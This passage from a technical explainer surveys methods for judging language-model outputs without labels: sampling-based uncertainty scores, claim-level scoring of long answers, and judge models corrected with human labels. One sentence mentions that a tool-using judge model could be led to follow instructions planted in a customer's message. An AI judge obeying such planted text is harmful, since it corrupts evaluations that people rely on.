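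These results seem to contradict the ones in *Nature*, but the experiments differ in important ways. Vashurin and colleagues included multiple-choice questions, where paraphrase hardly matters, and used models without instruction training. Nikitin and colleagues also found that methods based on token probabilities did relatively better on such models. The *Nature* comparison doesn't include perplexity. Semantic entropy beat an entropy over wordings in that comparison, but this doesn't show that it would beat perplexity, which did better than the entropy over wordings in Vashurin and colleagues' tests.

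CoCoA improved on perplexity in eight of nine combinations of model and task, usually by a few hundredths. Vashurin and colleagues chose multiplication because it worked better than addition, without a theoretical reason. Multiplying makes the score zero whenever all the samples match the answer perfectly, however improbable the answer is.

### Comparing only the final answer

For many tasks, a program can compare answers without a model of meaning. If a response ends in a number, a date or an option letter, the program can extract that part, convert it to a standard form and count matches. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, call the entropy of these extracted answers answer instability. They drew five samples for each of 130 prompts from each of two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models, giving 520 prompt-model combinations. The prompts were school mathematics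 problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. Their program treated 26 and 26.00 as the same number and took the majority answer as the model's response.

All five samples agreed in 421 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of them (9.5%). In the other 99 cases, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time. A company that accepted only unanimous answers would keep 81% of all answers and raise accuracy from about 81% to 90.5%, but it would still accept the 40 wrong ones.

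AUROC varied widely between tasks, from 0.963 on the constraint prompts to 0.680 on mathematics and 0.656 on multiple choice. On the constraint prompts, the program checked whether each response followed the rule and recorded the result, instead of extracting an answer. It was therefore measuring how often the responses were correct, and a company with such a check could reject the responses that fail it. The mathematics and multiple-choice results are a better guide than the average to how well instability identifies wrong answers when no such check exists.

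Arana and colleagues also report that instability performs about as well as semantic entropy. But their version of semantic entropy groups answers by exact match, so the two scores are nearly the same calculation, and the comparison doesn't show whether an entailment model would have helped.

Extraction could also solve the problem with dates. A program can read "1912" as a range from 1 January to 31 December and "15 April 1912" as a single day within it, then check whether the ranges overlap. Each type of answer needs its own rule, so the parcel company would need one for dates, one for amounts and a list of alternative names for its depots. Answers such as "the driver left it with a neighbor" would still have to be compared by meaning.

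### What each method needs

| Method | Samples in the tests | Token probabilities | Means of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | yes | entailment model |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | no | entailment model |
| Kernel language entropy | 10 | no | entailment model |
| Pairwise similarity | 10 | optional | word overlap, or a model |
| Embedding semantic entropy | 10 | yes | sentence encoder |
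| CoCoA | one answer plus M samples | yes | sentence-similarity model |
| Answer instability | 5 | no | extraction rule |

Generating the samples usually takes the most computation. Kuhn and colleagues note that DeBERTa compares two answers faster than a large model generates a single token, and that fewer than 20 samples are often enough. The comparisons take much more computation if a large model such as GPT-3.5 does them. For ten samples, semantic entropy compares between 9 and 45 pairs, depending on how many groups the answers form, while kernel language entropy always compares all 45. CoCoA compares only the chosen answer with each sample, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of samples rather than to the square of that number.

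## How is a long answer scored?

To score a long answer, a program usually splits it into small statements, scores each one and combines the scores. Bouchard and colleagues treat these as three separate stages, which let them compare methods that earlier papers had tested only a few at a time. All the methods they compared work from text alone, by sampling more answers to the same prompt and measuring how well the samples agree with the original.

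### Splitting the text

The units can be sentences or claims. Ordinary software can find the sentences, but extracting claims takes a language model. Suppose the parcel company's model writes, "Your parcel, last scanned at our Leeds depot, is lost, and we will refund £40 by 12 May." A second model might extract four claims: the parcel is lost, the parcel was last scanned at the Leeds depot, the refund is £40, and the refund will arrive by 12 May. The second model is instructed to replace pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense on its own.

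A sentence often contains both true and false claims. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average sentence contained about five claims, and 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences were right.

### Four ways to score a claim

Suppose the company samples five more letters. All five support the claims that the parcel is lost and that the refund is £40. Four support the claim about Leeds, and only one gives 12 May as the date.

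The simplest method compares the claim s with each whole sample y:

score(s) = (1/m) × (η(y₁, s) + η(y₂, s) + … + η(y_m, s))

Here m is the number of samples, and η measures how strongly a sample supports the claim, from 0 to 1. If η is 1 for support and 0 otherwise, the four claims score 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2.

This method comes from *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to sentences and, in a version called LUQ-Atomic, to claims. An entailment model gives the probabilities that the sample entails the claim (pₑ), contradicts it (p_c), or does neither. LUQ leaves out the third and sets η to pₑ / (pₑ + p_c). Bouchard and colleagues also tried setting η to pₑ alone and to 1 − p_c.

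The three versions differ most when a sample doesn't mention the claim. Suppose the probabilities are 0.04 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.95 for neither. LUQ's η is then 0.80, pₑ is 0.04, and 1 − p_c is 0.99. Only pₑ counts a missing mention as a lack of support, and it ranked claims best for every model and dataset that Bouchard and colleagues tested.

The second method splits the samples too, and compares each unit with the most similar one in each sample:

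score(s) = (1/m) × (max η(s′, s) over units s′ in y₁ + … + max η(s′, s) over units s′ in y_m)

Zhang and colleagues introduced this method for sentences, calling it LUQ-Pair, because entailment models may do worse on long texts. With 25 claims per text and ten samples, it needs 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons instead of 250, so Bouchard and colleagues ran it only on sentences. It could also miss a claim whose support is spread over two sentences.

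Farquhar and colleagues developed the third method to extend semantic entropy to long texts. They had first considered regenerating each sentence, but the new sentence might describe a person's family when the old one described their job. Instead, a language model writes a question that the claim would answer, such as "When will the refund arrive?", and the original model answers it several times. In Bouchard and colleagues' general version, the score is the average agreement between the first answer a₀ and the others:

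score(s) = (1/m) × (η(a₀, a₁) + … + η(a₀, a_m))

Farquhar and colleagues generated three new answers per question, added the original claim, and computed the semantic entropy of the four. If a claim had several questions, they averaged the entropies. They tested this method on 150 hand-checked claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4. It detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

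The fourth method comes from Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. It draws a network with a node for each sample and each claim, and links a claim to every sample that supports it. A claim's confidence is its centrality in this network. The most successful version, closeness centrality, is high when a claim is few steps away from everything else. In Bouchard and colleagues' notation, with n claims,

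closeness(s) = (m + 2(n − 1)) / (sum of the distances from s to all other nodes)

The numerator is the smallest possible sum of steps, counting one step to each sample and two to each other claim. For the letter, with five samples and three other claims, it is 5 + 2 × 3 = 11.

| Claim | Samples that support it | Share of samples | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is lost | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
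| The last scan was at Leeds | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| The refund is £40 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| The refund will arrive by 12 May | 1 | 0.2 | 0.58 |

The date claim is one step from sample 1, three steps from each of the other four samples, and two steps from each of the other three claims. These distances add up to 19, so its closeness is 11/19, or 0.58. If only sample 5 had supported it, its closeness would have been 0.52, because sample 5 doesn't mention Leeds and the Leeds claim would then be four steps away. Unlike a simple count of supporting samples, closeness therefore depends on how well those samples agree with the rest. The full method also adds claims that appear only in the samples, which roughly triples the number of claims.

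### Combining the scores

The mean of 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2 is 0.75, which doesn't show that the date scored low. The minimum is 0.2, which shows that something is wrong but would be the same if all four claims scored 0.2. The geometric mean is 0.63. If the program drops every claim below 0.5, the mean of the remaining three rises to 0.93, but the letter no longer includes the date when the customer should expect the money.

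The best choice depends on what the score should predict. Bouchard and colleagues measured how well each combined score correlated with the share of true claims in a text. The plain mean did best overall, and the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But the minimum may suit the parcel company better if a single wrong promise makes a letter unusable.

Splitting a text makes its overall score moderately more accurate. On biographies, the mean of the claim scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the share of true claims. Applied to whole texts, the similarity measure BERTScore reached 0.59 and semantic entropy reached 0.37. Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage for LUQ over semantic entropy. For three open models, the correlation between uncertainty and factual accuracy was −0.72 to −0.78 with LUQ and −0.51 to −0.59 with semantic entropy. LUQ's correlation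 was weaker for GPT-4 (−0.60), whose biographies were mostly accurate and which often declined to answer when it lacked knowledge.

The advantage over BERTScore is small, so a company that only wants to rank its letters could reasonably skip the splitting. The stronger reason to split is to find out which claims are doubtful.

### How the methods compare

Bouchard and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered the 400 questions in a new dataset, FactScore-STEM-Geo, about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The researchers drew ten samples per prompt. To get labels, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each claim or sentence with the relevant Wikipedia article, and left out subjective claims.

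The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how many extra model outputs each method needs for a text of five sentences and 25 claims.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against whole samples | 0.77 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Claims in a graph | 0.77 | 0.69 | 31 |
| Claims turned into questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 176 |
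| Sentences against whole samples | 0.69 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Sentences matched to sentences | 0.64 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Sentences turned into questions | 0.67 | 0.59 | 65 |

The simplest claim method was the best or within 0.01 of the best for every model and dataset. The graph method was ahead in eight of the ten cases, but always by less than 0.01. It also had five versions to choose from, compared with three for the simplest method, and the researchers used the labels to pick the best one.

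The simplest method needs only a few samples. Going from one sample to three raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, and using more than five usually added less than 0.01.

None of the methods was well calibrated. With pₑ, the simplest method had calibration errors of 0.10 to 0.17, and closeness had errors of 0.09 to 0.21. PageRank, another graph measure, ranked claims nearly as well as closeness but had errors above 0.6. Its scores add up to one across all the nodes, so in a network of 80 nodes the average score is about 0.01, even if most of the claims are true. A company could use PageRank to decide which claims to check first, but could not use its scores as probabilities.

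### Why the simplest method did as well

The number of samples that support a claim is already a graph measure, called degree centrality. Closeness centrality adds only indirect links, which at most lower the date's score in the letter from 0.58 to 0.52.

Jiang and colleagues did find a benefit from these links. Averaged over three models and two sample sizes, closeness raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.87 on biographies and from 0.76 to 0.79 on a second set of topics. But their simple count used yes-or-no decisions. With five samples, it can take only six values, so many claims tie, and closeness can break some of the ties. Bouchard and colleagues average entailment probabilities, which rarely tie, and this may be why closeness helped so little in their case.

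Questions did badly because many small claims don't have a suitable question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Asked "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model can correctly answer "comedian" or "writer", and the disagreement makes a true claim look doubtful. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues extracted about seven claims per biography, while Bouchard and colleagues extracted more than 20. Larger claims, such as a full list of someone's professions, are easier to turn into questions.

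The ranking of the methods isn't settled. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on 7,407 claims, about a quarter of them false. Checking claims against samples had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.65, while semantic entropy adapted to claims reached 0.78 to 0.85. The paper's own graph method, which measures how hard it is to reach a claim by a random walk through the network, reached 0.81 to 0.86. Both papers used ten samples, so the difference between their results probably comes from details such as how the programs split the text and tested for support.

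Another method requires access to token probabilities. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) scores each token by how uncertain the model was about it and how much the meanings of the candidate tokens contradict one another, then combines these scores for each claim. A choice between two prices would count for more than a choice between two synonyms. According to the paper, leading claim-level methods still miss too many false claims when tuned to raise few false alarms.

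### Removing weak claims

Jiang and colleagues use the scores to rewrite the answer. Their program collects claims from several samples, drops those with low confidence, and has a language model combine the rest into a new text. When they required 95% of the remaining claims to be true, filtering by closeness kept 70% more true claims than filtering by the best of the other scores.

In Bouchard and colleagues' experiment, dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. A typical biography had 22 claims, about 16 right and six wrong. Filtering would remove about five of the wrong claims and six of the right ones, leaving about ten right and one wrong.

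That may be a good trade-off for a biography, which can leave out details, but a letter may need all its claims. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that the filtered text looks more certain than the original, although some errors remain. Their software therefore keeps the original text and the scores of the deleted claims, so a person can see what is missing.

The company would also have to choose a threshold. Bouchard and colleagues report that a threshold tuned on one dataset works almost as well on the other, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. However, the tuned thresholds for Llama 4's claims about science and geography reached an F1 of about 0.84, which is about what accepting every claim would have given. The test is therefore little evidence that a stricter threshold would also work on a different dataset.

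### Checking claims against outside sources

Comparing claims with an outside source can catch a mistake that the model makes every time, which sampling cannot. For example, the model may always promise refunds within five days when the company's policy is ten days. The comparison can also confirm a true detail that appears in only one sample.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) made this kind of check a standard way to evaluate long texts. It splits a biography into claims, has a language model compare each one with the person's Wikipedia article, and reports the share that the article supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) uses a search engine instead of a fixed article. A language model writes search queries for each claim, reads the results and decides whether they support it.

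Such checks depend on what the source covers, so they come closer to measuring whether the source supports a claim (grounding) than whether the claim is true. Bouchard and colleagues told their grader to mark a claim wrong if the article doesn't mention it, which means a true claim can be marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues excluded topics with short Wikipedia pages to reduce this problem.

The model that compares the claims with the source can also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between FActScore and human judgments, which is high but not perfect. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade some of Gemini's decisions, the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences. Gemini's decisions served as the labels in their experiment, so some of the errors attributed to the sampling methods may be grading errors.

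Researchers now use claim-level checks on harder material than biographies. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares models' conclusions with those of 185 recent medical reviews. The best of seven models released by September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a factual precision of 0.44 (the share of its facts that matched the published conclusions) and a factual recall of 0.45 (the share of facts in the published conclusions that it included).

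### Do models voice doubt in long answers?

If a model wrote "I'm not sure about the date" whenever it lacked the knowledge, the company could find weak claims without any samples. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this. Its benchmark has about 4,000 questions that ask for a long answer covering specific points, such as a film's director, release date and running time. Each point also has its own short question with a known answer.

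The researchers first asked the model each short question five times. If all five answers were wrong, they counted the point as unknown to the model. They then asked for the long answer and told the model to flag anything it was unsure of.

In long answers, the ten models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, voiced doubt about only 0.8% to 6.0% of the points they didn't know. The range was similar for short questions, at 0.5% to 5.4%. When the models did voice doubt, it was often misplaced. Only 14% of GPT-4's expressions of doubt in long answers concerned points it didn't know. The lack of a hedge was therefore no reason to trust a claim from these models. All ten date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

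Yang and colleagues then trained two small models to express doubt. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B's long answers. In the last column, a point counts as handled well if the model knew it and got it right, or didn't know it and expressed doubt.

| Method | Unknown points with doubt | Known points answered correctly | All points handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.1% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
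| Ten examples in the prompt | 12.5% | 75.8% | 51.5% |
| Training on long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.1% |
| Training on long and short answers | 34.2% | 65.7% | 53.6% |

Training made the model express far more uncertainty, but it also made it answer fewer of the points it could get right, so the overall score hardly changed. The trained model might still suit the parcel company if a false promise does more harm than an unnecessary hedge.

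### What claim scores miss

Claim scores don't detect omissions. If a letter omits that the customer must return a form, every claim in it can still score 1.0. Measuring omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. In the health benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a recall of 0.46 on the published facts, slightly higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's, but its precision was only 0.28. Precision alone would not show that the two models covered about the same amount.

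When no such list exists, the SAFE paper estimates recall from a target number of facts, K. If a letter should contain six facts and has three that the records support, its recall is 0.5. This doesn't check whether they are the right three. The samples might give a better clue, because a claim that appears in most of them but not in the original letter could be an omission.

Splitting also discards the connections between claims. "We can't offer a refund because the parcel was insured" might be split into "the company can't offer a refund" and "the parcel was insured". Both could be true even if the insurance has nothing to do with the refund. Shuffling a letter's paragraphs could also leave every claim's score unchanged, and a letter full of true claims may still not answer the customer's question.

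Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Monocle*, try to keep the benefits of splitting a long text while still assessing its overall structure. One judge model grades each section, and another combines those grades, taking organization and logical flow into account. They test this on 92 model-written academic papers and give the judges human-graded examples.

Finally, splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One misrepresented the original text, 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense, and the model had missed three claims. These figures are very good, but they come from 15 short factual texts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes claims can stand alone, which isn't always the case. For example, "We will refund £40 if you return the form by Friday" could become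 "the company will refund £40", which leaves out the condition.

Splitting can also count one fact several times. The instructions that Bouchard and colleagues used include an example that splits one phrase about the astronaut Michael Collins into three claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the year were wrong, two of the three claims would still be right, and the phrase would score 0.67.

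## Can a model judge the output, and how many human labels does that save?

A judge model can grade outputs that no other label-free measure handles well, but people still have to check a sample of its grades to correct for its errors. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, it reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Judges are most useful when good answers can differ so much that disagreement among samples is little evidence of poor quality, as with letters of apology. Older metrics based on word overlap, such as BLEU and ROUGE, need a reference text and give low scores to good outputs with different wording. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how judge models replaced these metrics for much evaluation work because they can follow written instructions about what to look for. A judge can assess whether a letter answers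 the customer's question, which claim scores don't measure.

### Grades, comparisons and rubrics

In single grading, the judge reads one output and returns a score, such as a number from 1 to 5 or the probability that the output is correct. The parcel company could send only the letters that score above a threshold. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs and picks the better one. It doesn't need a consistent scale to do this, but the result is only a ranking, and the better of two letters may still promise the wrong refund.

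A rubric lists the criteria for the judge to apply. A rubric for a refund letter might require that the amount match company policy, that the letter give a date, and that it tell the customer to return a form. The last criterion would catch a letter that left out the instruction about the form.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites research showing that models used as judges rate their own outputs more favorably than other models' outputs, prefer long outputs and ones with lists regardless of quality, and are affected by the order of the options. Averaging over both orders reduces the effect of order, as it does with multiple-choice options. It doesn't help with length or self-preference, because swapping two outputs doesn't change how long they are or which model wrote them.

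Judges can also report too many faults. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested judges on responses to instructions with formal constraints, such as a word limit. In one test, the judge reported 55% of the satisfied constraints as violated. Stating what would count as acceptable reduced this to 41%.

### What the judge needs to read

A reference answer is a ground-truth label, so a company without labels has no reference answers. But it often has the material the output was based on, such as the parcel's tracking record and the refund policy. Kumar and colleagues measured how much source material like this helps by giving the same judge the same output with and without it.

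In one example, a system had to answer a question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs without the passages, but it flagged the answer when it had them, because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

Three judges assessed claims that people had checked against documents. Their balanced accuracies were 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad claims the judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for the missing documents.

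A reference answer helped the judge on questions with a single correct answer but hurt it on news summaries. Giving the judge the source article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The reference without the article didn't help either, with a balanced accuracy of 0.552, compared with 0.565 when the judge saw only the summary it was judging. This is probably because an article has many good summaries, and the judge treats differences from the reference as errors. A company that gave its judge a single example letter to compare against might have the same problem.

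A judge shown only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall (the share of real errors found) that it had with the full source. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite them for every complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Using the judge's complaints to revise outputs can make them worse. In another test, a judge read responses but not the instructions behind them, and the model revised its responses to address the judge's complaints. The share of constraints satisfied fell from 84% to 70%, whereas it rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without being given any complaints. Hiding the whole instruction is extreme, but the share fell nearly as much when the judge could read the user's request but not the constraints.

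These results come from a company's own researchers, who wrote down 83 predictions before running any tests. They tested 81, and only 32 met the numerical threshold they had set, so the individual measurements are better supported than the theory behind them.

### Judges that run their own checks

Some judges can look up missing evidence themselves. In their survey, You et al. call this approach "Agent-as-a-Judge" and require at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies a specific point, or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check. Asking the same judge five times and taking a vote doesn't count. For a refund letter, such a judge might extract the promised amount, retrieve the parcel's record, calculate the refund under the policy, and compare the two amounts. Among the 34 tool-using judges they examined, code execution and search were the most common tools.

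The survey compares both kinds of judge on three benchmarks, in which the judge picks the better of two responses. All the judges use models with seven or eight billion parameters. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Benchmark | TIR-Judge, which can run code | Four other judges that run checks | Three judges that only reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1 | 52.0 to 87.6 | 80.1 to 86.0 |
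| RM-Bench | 83.7 | 50.2 to 66.9 | 70.4 to 73.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.7 | 44.8 to 51.9 | 64.6 to 67.7 |

Running checks gave no consistent advantage. However, the benchmarks use fixed pairs of responses, many of which a judge can assess from the text alone, so they provide little evidence about cases like the refund letter, where the deciding fact is in a database.

Each check also takes time and computation. The judge may retrieve the wrong record or misread the right one, and its verdict will still appear to be supported by evidence. Access to tools creates a security risk too, because a customer's message could contain instructions that the judge follows.

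### How judge errors distort a score

To estimate a model's average quality, the simplest method is to count the outputs that the judge accepts. Let b be the model's true score, meaning the share of its outputs that are good. Let p be the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and q the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Dorner and colleagues define the judge's bias as its average score minus the true score:

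bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term is the share of outputs that are bad but accepted, and the second is the share that are good but rejected. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 60% of bad ones. A model with a true score of 0.9 then gets a judged score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. Models with true scores of 0.8 and 0.6 get 0.80 and 0.70. The judged score is too low for the best model, too high for the worst, and correct for the middle one only because the two kinds of error cancel.

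These three models keep their correct order because p and q are the same for all of them. In practice, p and q can differ between models. The judge may rate one model's style higher, or it may make the same mistakes as that model and mark them as correct.

A judge can rank two models in the wrong order even if it agrees with human graders on 95% of each model's outputs. Suppose model A has a true score of 0.90 and model B has a true score of 0.85. If all of the judge's errors on A are good outputs that it rejects, A gets 0.85. If all of its errors on B are bad outputs that it accepts, B gets 0.90.

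A judge with agreement a can be biased by up to 1 − a in either direction, so its ranking of two models is certain to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − a). Leading models often differ by only a point or two, so without further assumptions, ranking them reliably would require more than 99% agreement for every model.

A judge can even reverse a whole ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more. It disagrees with the judge only on those five, so it scores 95%. Model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. It is more accurate than Model A but scores only 90%, because each correct answer beyond the judge's 80 lowers a model's score by one point.

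Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to grade the ten best models on a 2024 leaderboard, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. They also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random, and its ranking was almost perfect. So for ranking models, whether a judge's errors favor some models over others matters more than how many errors it makes.

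### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Write s for an output's true score (1 if good, 0 if bad) and j for the judge's score. People label n outputs chosen at random, and the judge scores those and N others:

estimate = (average of j over the N others) + (average of s − j over the n labeled outputs)

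Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 9,600 letters. Staff check another 400 and accept 61% of them, while the judge accepts 71% of the same 400. The judge's rate is ten points too high on those 400, so the estimated share of letters that staff would accept is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

This estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, but it can be less precise than the labels alone. With the judge from the earlier example and a model whose true score is 0.9, s has a variance of 0.09, while s − j has a variance of 0.13. Subtracting the judge's score adds noise in this case. The solution is to give the judge a weight, w:

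estimate = (average of s over the labeled outputs) + w × (average of j over the others − average of j over the labeled outputs)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the first formula. If N is very large, the average of j over the others has almost no error, and the variance of the estimate is

(Var(s) − 2w Cov(s, j) + w² Var(j)) / n

This is smallest when w = Cov(s, j) / Var(j). Substituting that weight gives

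variance = Var(s) × (1 − r²) / n

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. Labels alone give a variance of Var(s) / n. Adding the judge is therefore equivalent to multiplying the number of labels by

saving = 1 / (1 − r²)

The table applies this to the judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 60% of bad ones.

| True score | Judge's score | Agreement | r² | Saving |
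|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 1.40 |

For the middle model, 400 labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as 533 labels alone. The judge has no bias on this model, but that doesn't help much, because the company has to use its labels to find that out. The judge saves the fewest labels on the model where it agrees with people most often. If 95% of a model's outputs are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time but saves no labels.

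### When the saving cannot exceed two

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better than this weighted estimate when the scores are yes or no, people label a random sample, and the method doesn't model how the scores depend on the prompt. They then prove that r² is at most 0.5, and the saving therefore at most two, whenever

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ true score of the model

The second inequality means the judge makes at least as many errors as the model has bad outputs. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are bad, and a judge rejects all of them but also rejects an equal number of good outputs. Only half of its rejections are correct, and its saving is 1.9. More judge scores wouldn't raise this figure, because the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

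Only the first row of the table meets the condition, since 0.87 is below 0.9. The savings in the other two rows are still below two, so breaking the condition allows a larger saving but doesn't guarantee one.

The condition is likely to hold when a company evaluates a new model that is better than any available judge, provided that judging an output is about as hard as producing it. If judging is much easier, the judge may make fewer errors than the model. If it makes half as many, the upper limit on the saving in labels rises to a factor of four. The limit is much lower than two if the model correctly answers every question that the judge does, and some others. For yes-or-no questions, the saving is then at most a factor of 1.125.

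On MMLU, the saving in labels exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In other cases it was often far below two, and it stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, which is weaker than GPT-4. On MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot responses, the saving came close to a factor of two for some of the six models but never reached it.

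A judge that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts saves somewhat more human labels. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each model's answer, the savings factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was better than the judge. They prove a similar limit for graded scores, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

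Splitting the questions by subject didn't help much either. The saving was below two in all 57 MMLU subjects when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, and above two in only six when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

The factor-two limit applies to unbiased estimates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias in return for less random error. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make the observed labels and judge scores most probable. With few labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible, so they restrict them to a range.

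The range comes from the labels. Suppose staff find 20 bad letters in their sample and the judge has rejected 12 of them. If every rejection rate is assumed to be equally likely at the start, there is a 75% chance that the true rate is between about 0.47 and 0.71. The search then considers only rates in that range. More labels make the range narrower.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the restriction reduced squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that already used the judge, about as much as adding 10% more labels would. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group reduced squared error by up to about 30%, equivalent to roughly 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

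Shen and colleagues also work out how much a judge would save if its error rates were known exactly:

saving = 1 + (N / n) × r²

With 400 labels, 9,600 other letters and an r² of 0.25, the judge would cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 7 if its error rates were already known. When the company has to estimate those rates from the same 400 labels, the factor is only 1.32. Because it has to do this again for every model, it loses most of the judge's potential value.

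Reusing error rates from an earlier model can bias the company's estimate. Suppose the judge rejected 60% of the earlier model's bad letters but rejects only 50% of the new model's, because the new mistakes are harder to spot. It accepts 90% of good letters from either model. If 80% of the new letters are good, the judge accepts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of them. Correcting this with the old rates gives (0.82 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 84%, and scoring more letters would not remove the four-point error. Overestimating the share of good letters that the judge accepts by the same ten points would cause an error four times as large, because there are four times as many good letters as bad ones.

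### Combining several cheap signals

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains for its method, LACE, which estimates how a model's accuracy varies with a property of the questions, such as difficulty or length. LACE uses six signals for each answer: a judge's average grade over three differently worded prompts, the disagreement among those grades, the model's own stated confidence, and comparisons with answers from three other models.

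The formula extends prediction-powered inference. For questions near a given difficulty z,

estimate(z) = (average of s over labeled questions near z) − Σₖ wₖ(z) × (average of signal k over labeled questions near z − average of signal k over all questions near z)

Each signal has its own weight, and the weights can change with z. The signals don't have to be calibrated. If a judge's grades are all 0.2 too high, the error cancels in the subtraction.

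Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight benchmarks of 500 questions each, with 50, 100 or 200 labels. On average, the squared error was 5.5 times smaller than with labels alone. The experiment differs from Dorner and colleagues' setting in several ways, so this result does not necessarily contradict the factor-two limit.

The judge was usually much stronger than the models it graded. Claude Opus 4.6 graded Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B, so the condition for the limit probably didn't hold. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gain was still 3.8 when the small model Llama 3.1 8B replaced Opus as both the judge and one of the three comparison models.

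The limit also concerns a single score for each output. With only the judge's grade, LACE's gain was 1.05, well within the limit. The comparisons with other models' answers contributed most, and removing them cut the gain by about half. A second answer to the same question may help the judge notice errors it would otherwise miss. But combining signals doesn't by itself avoid the limit, because a program could merge all six into one graded score. The limit for graded scores would then apply unless the merged score predicted correctness well enough to break the condition.

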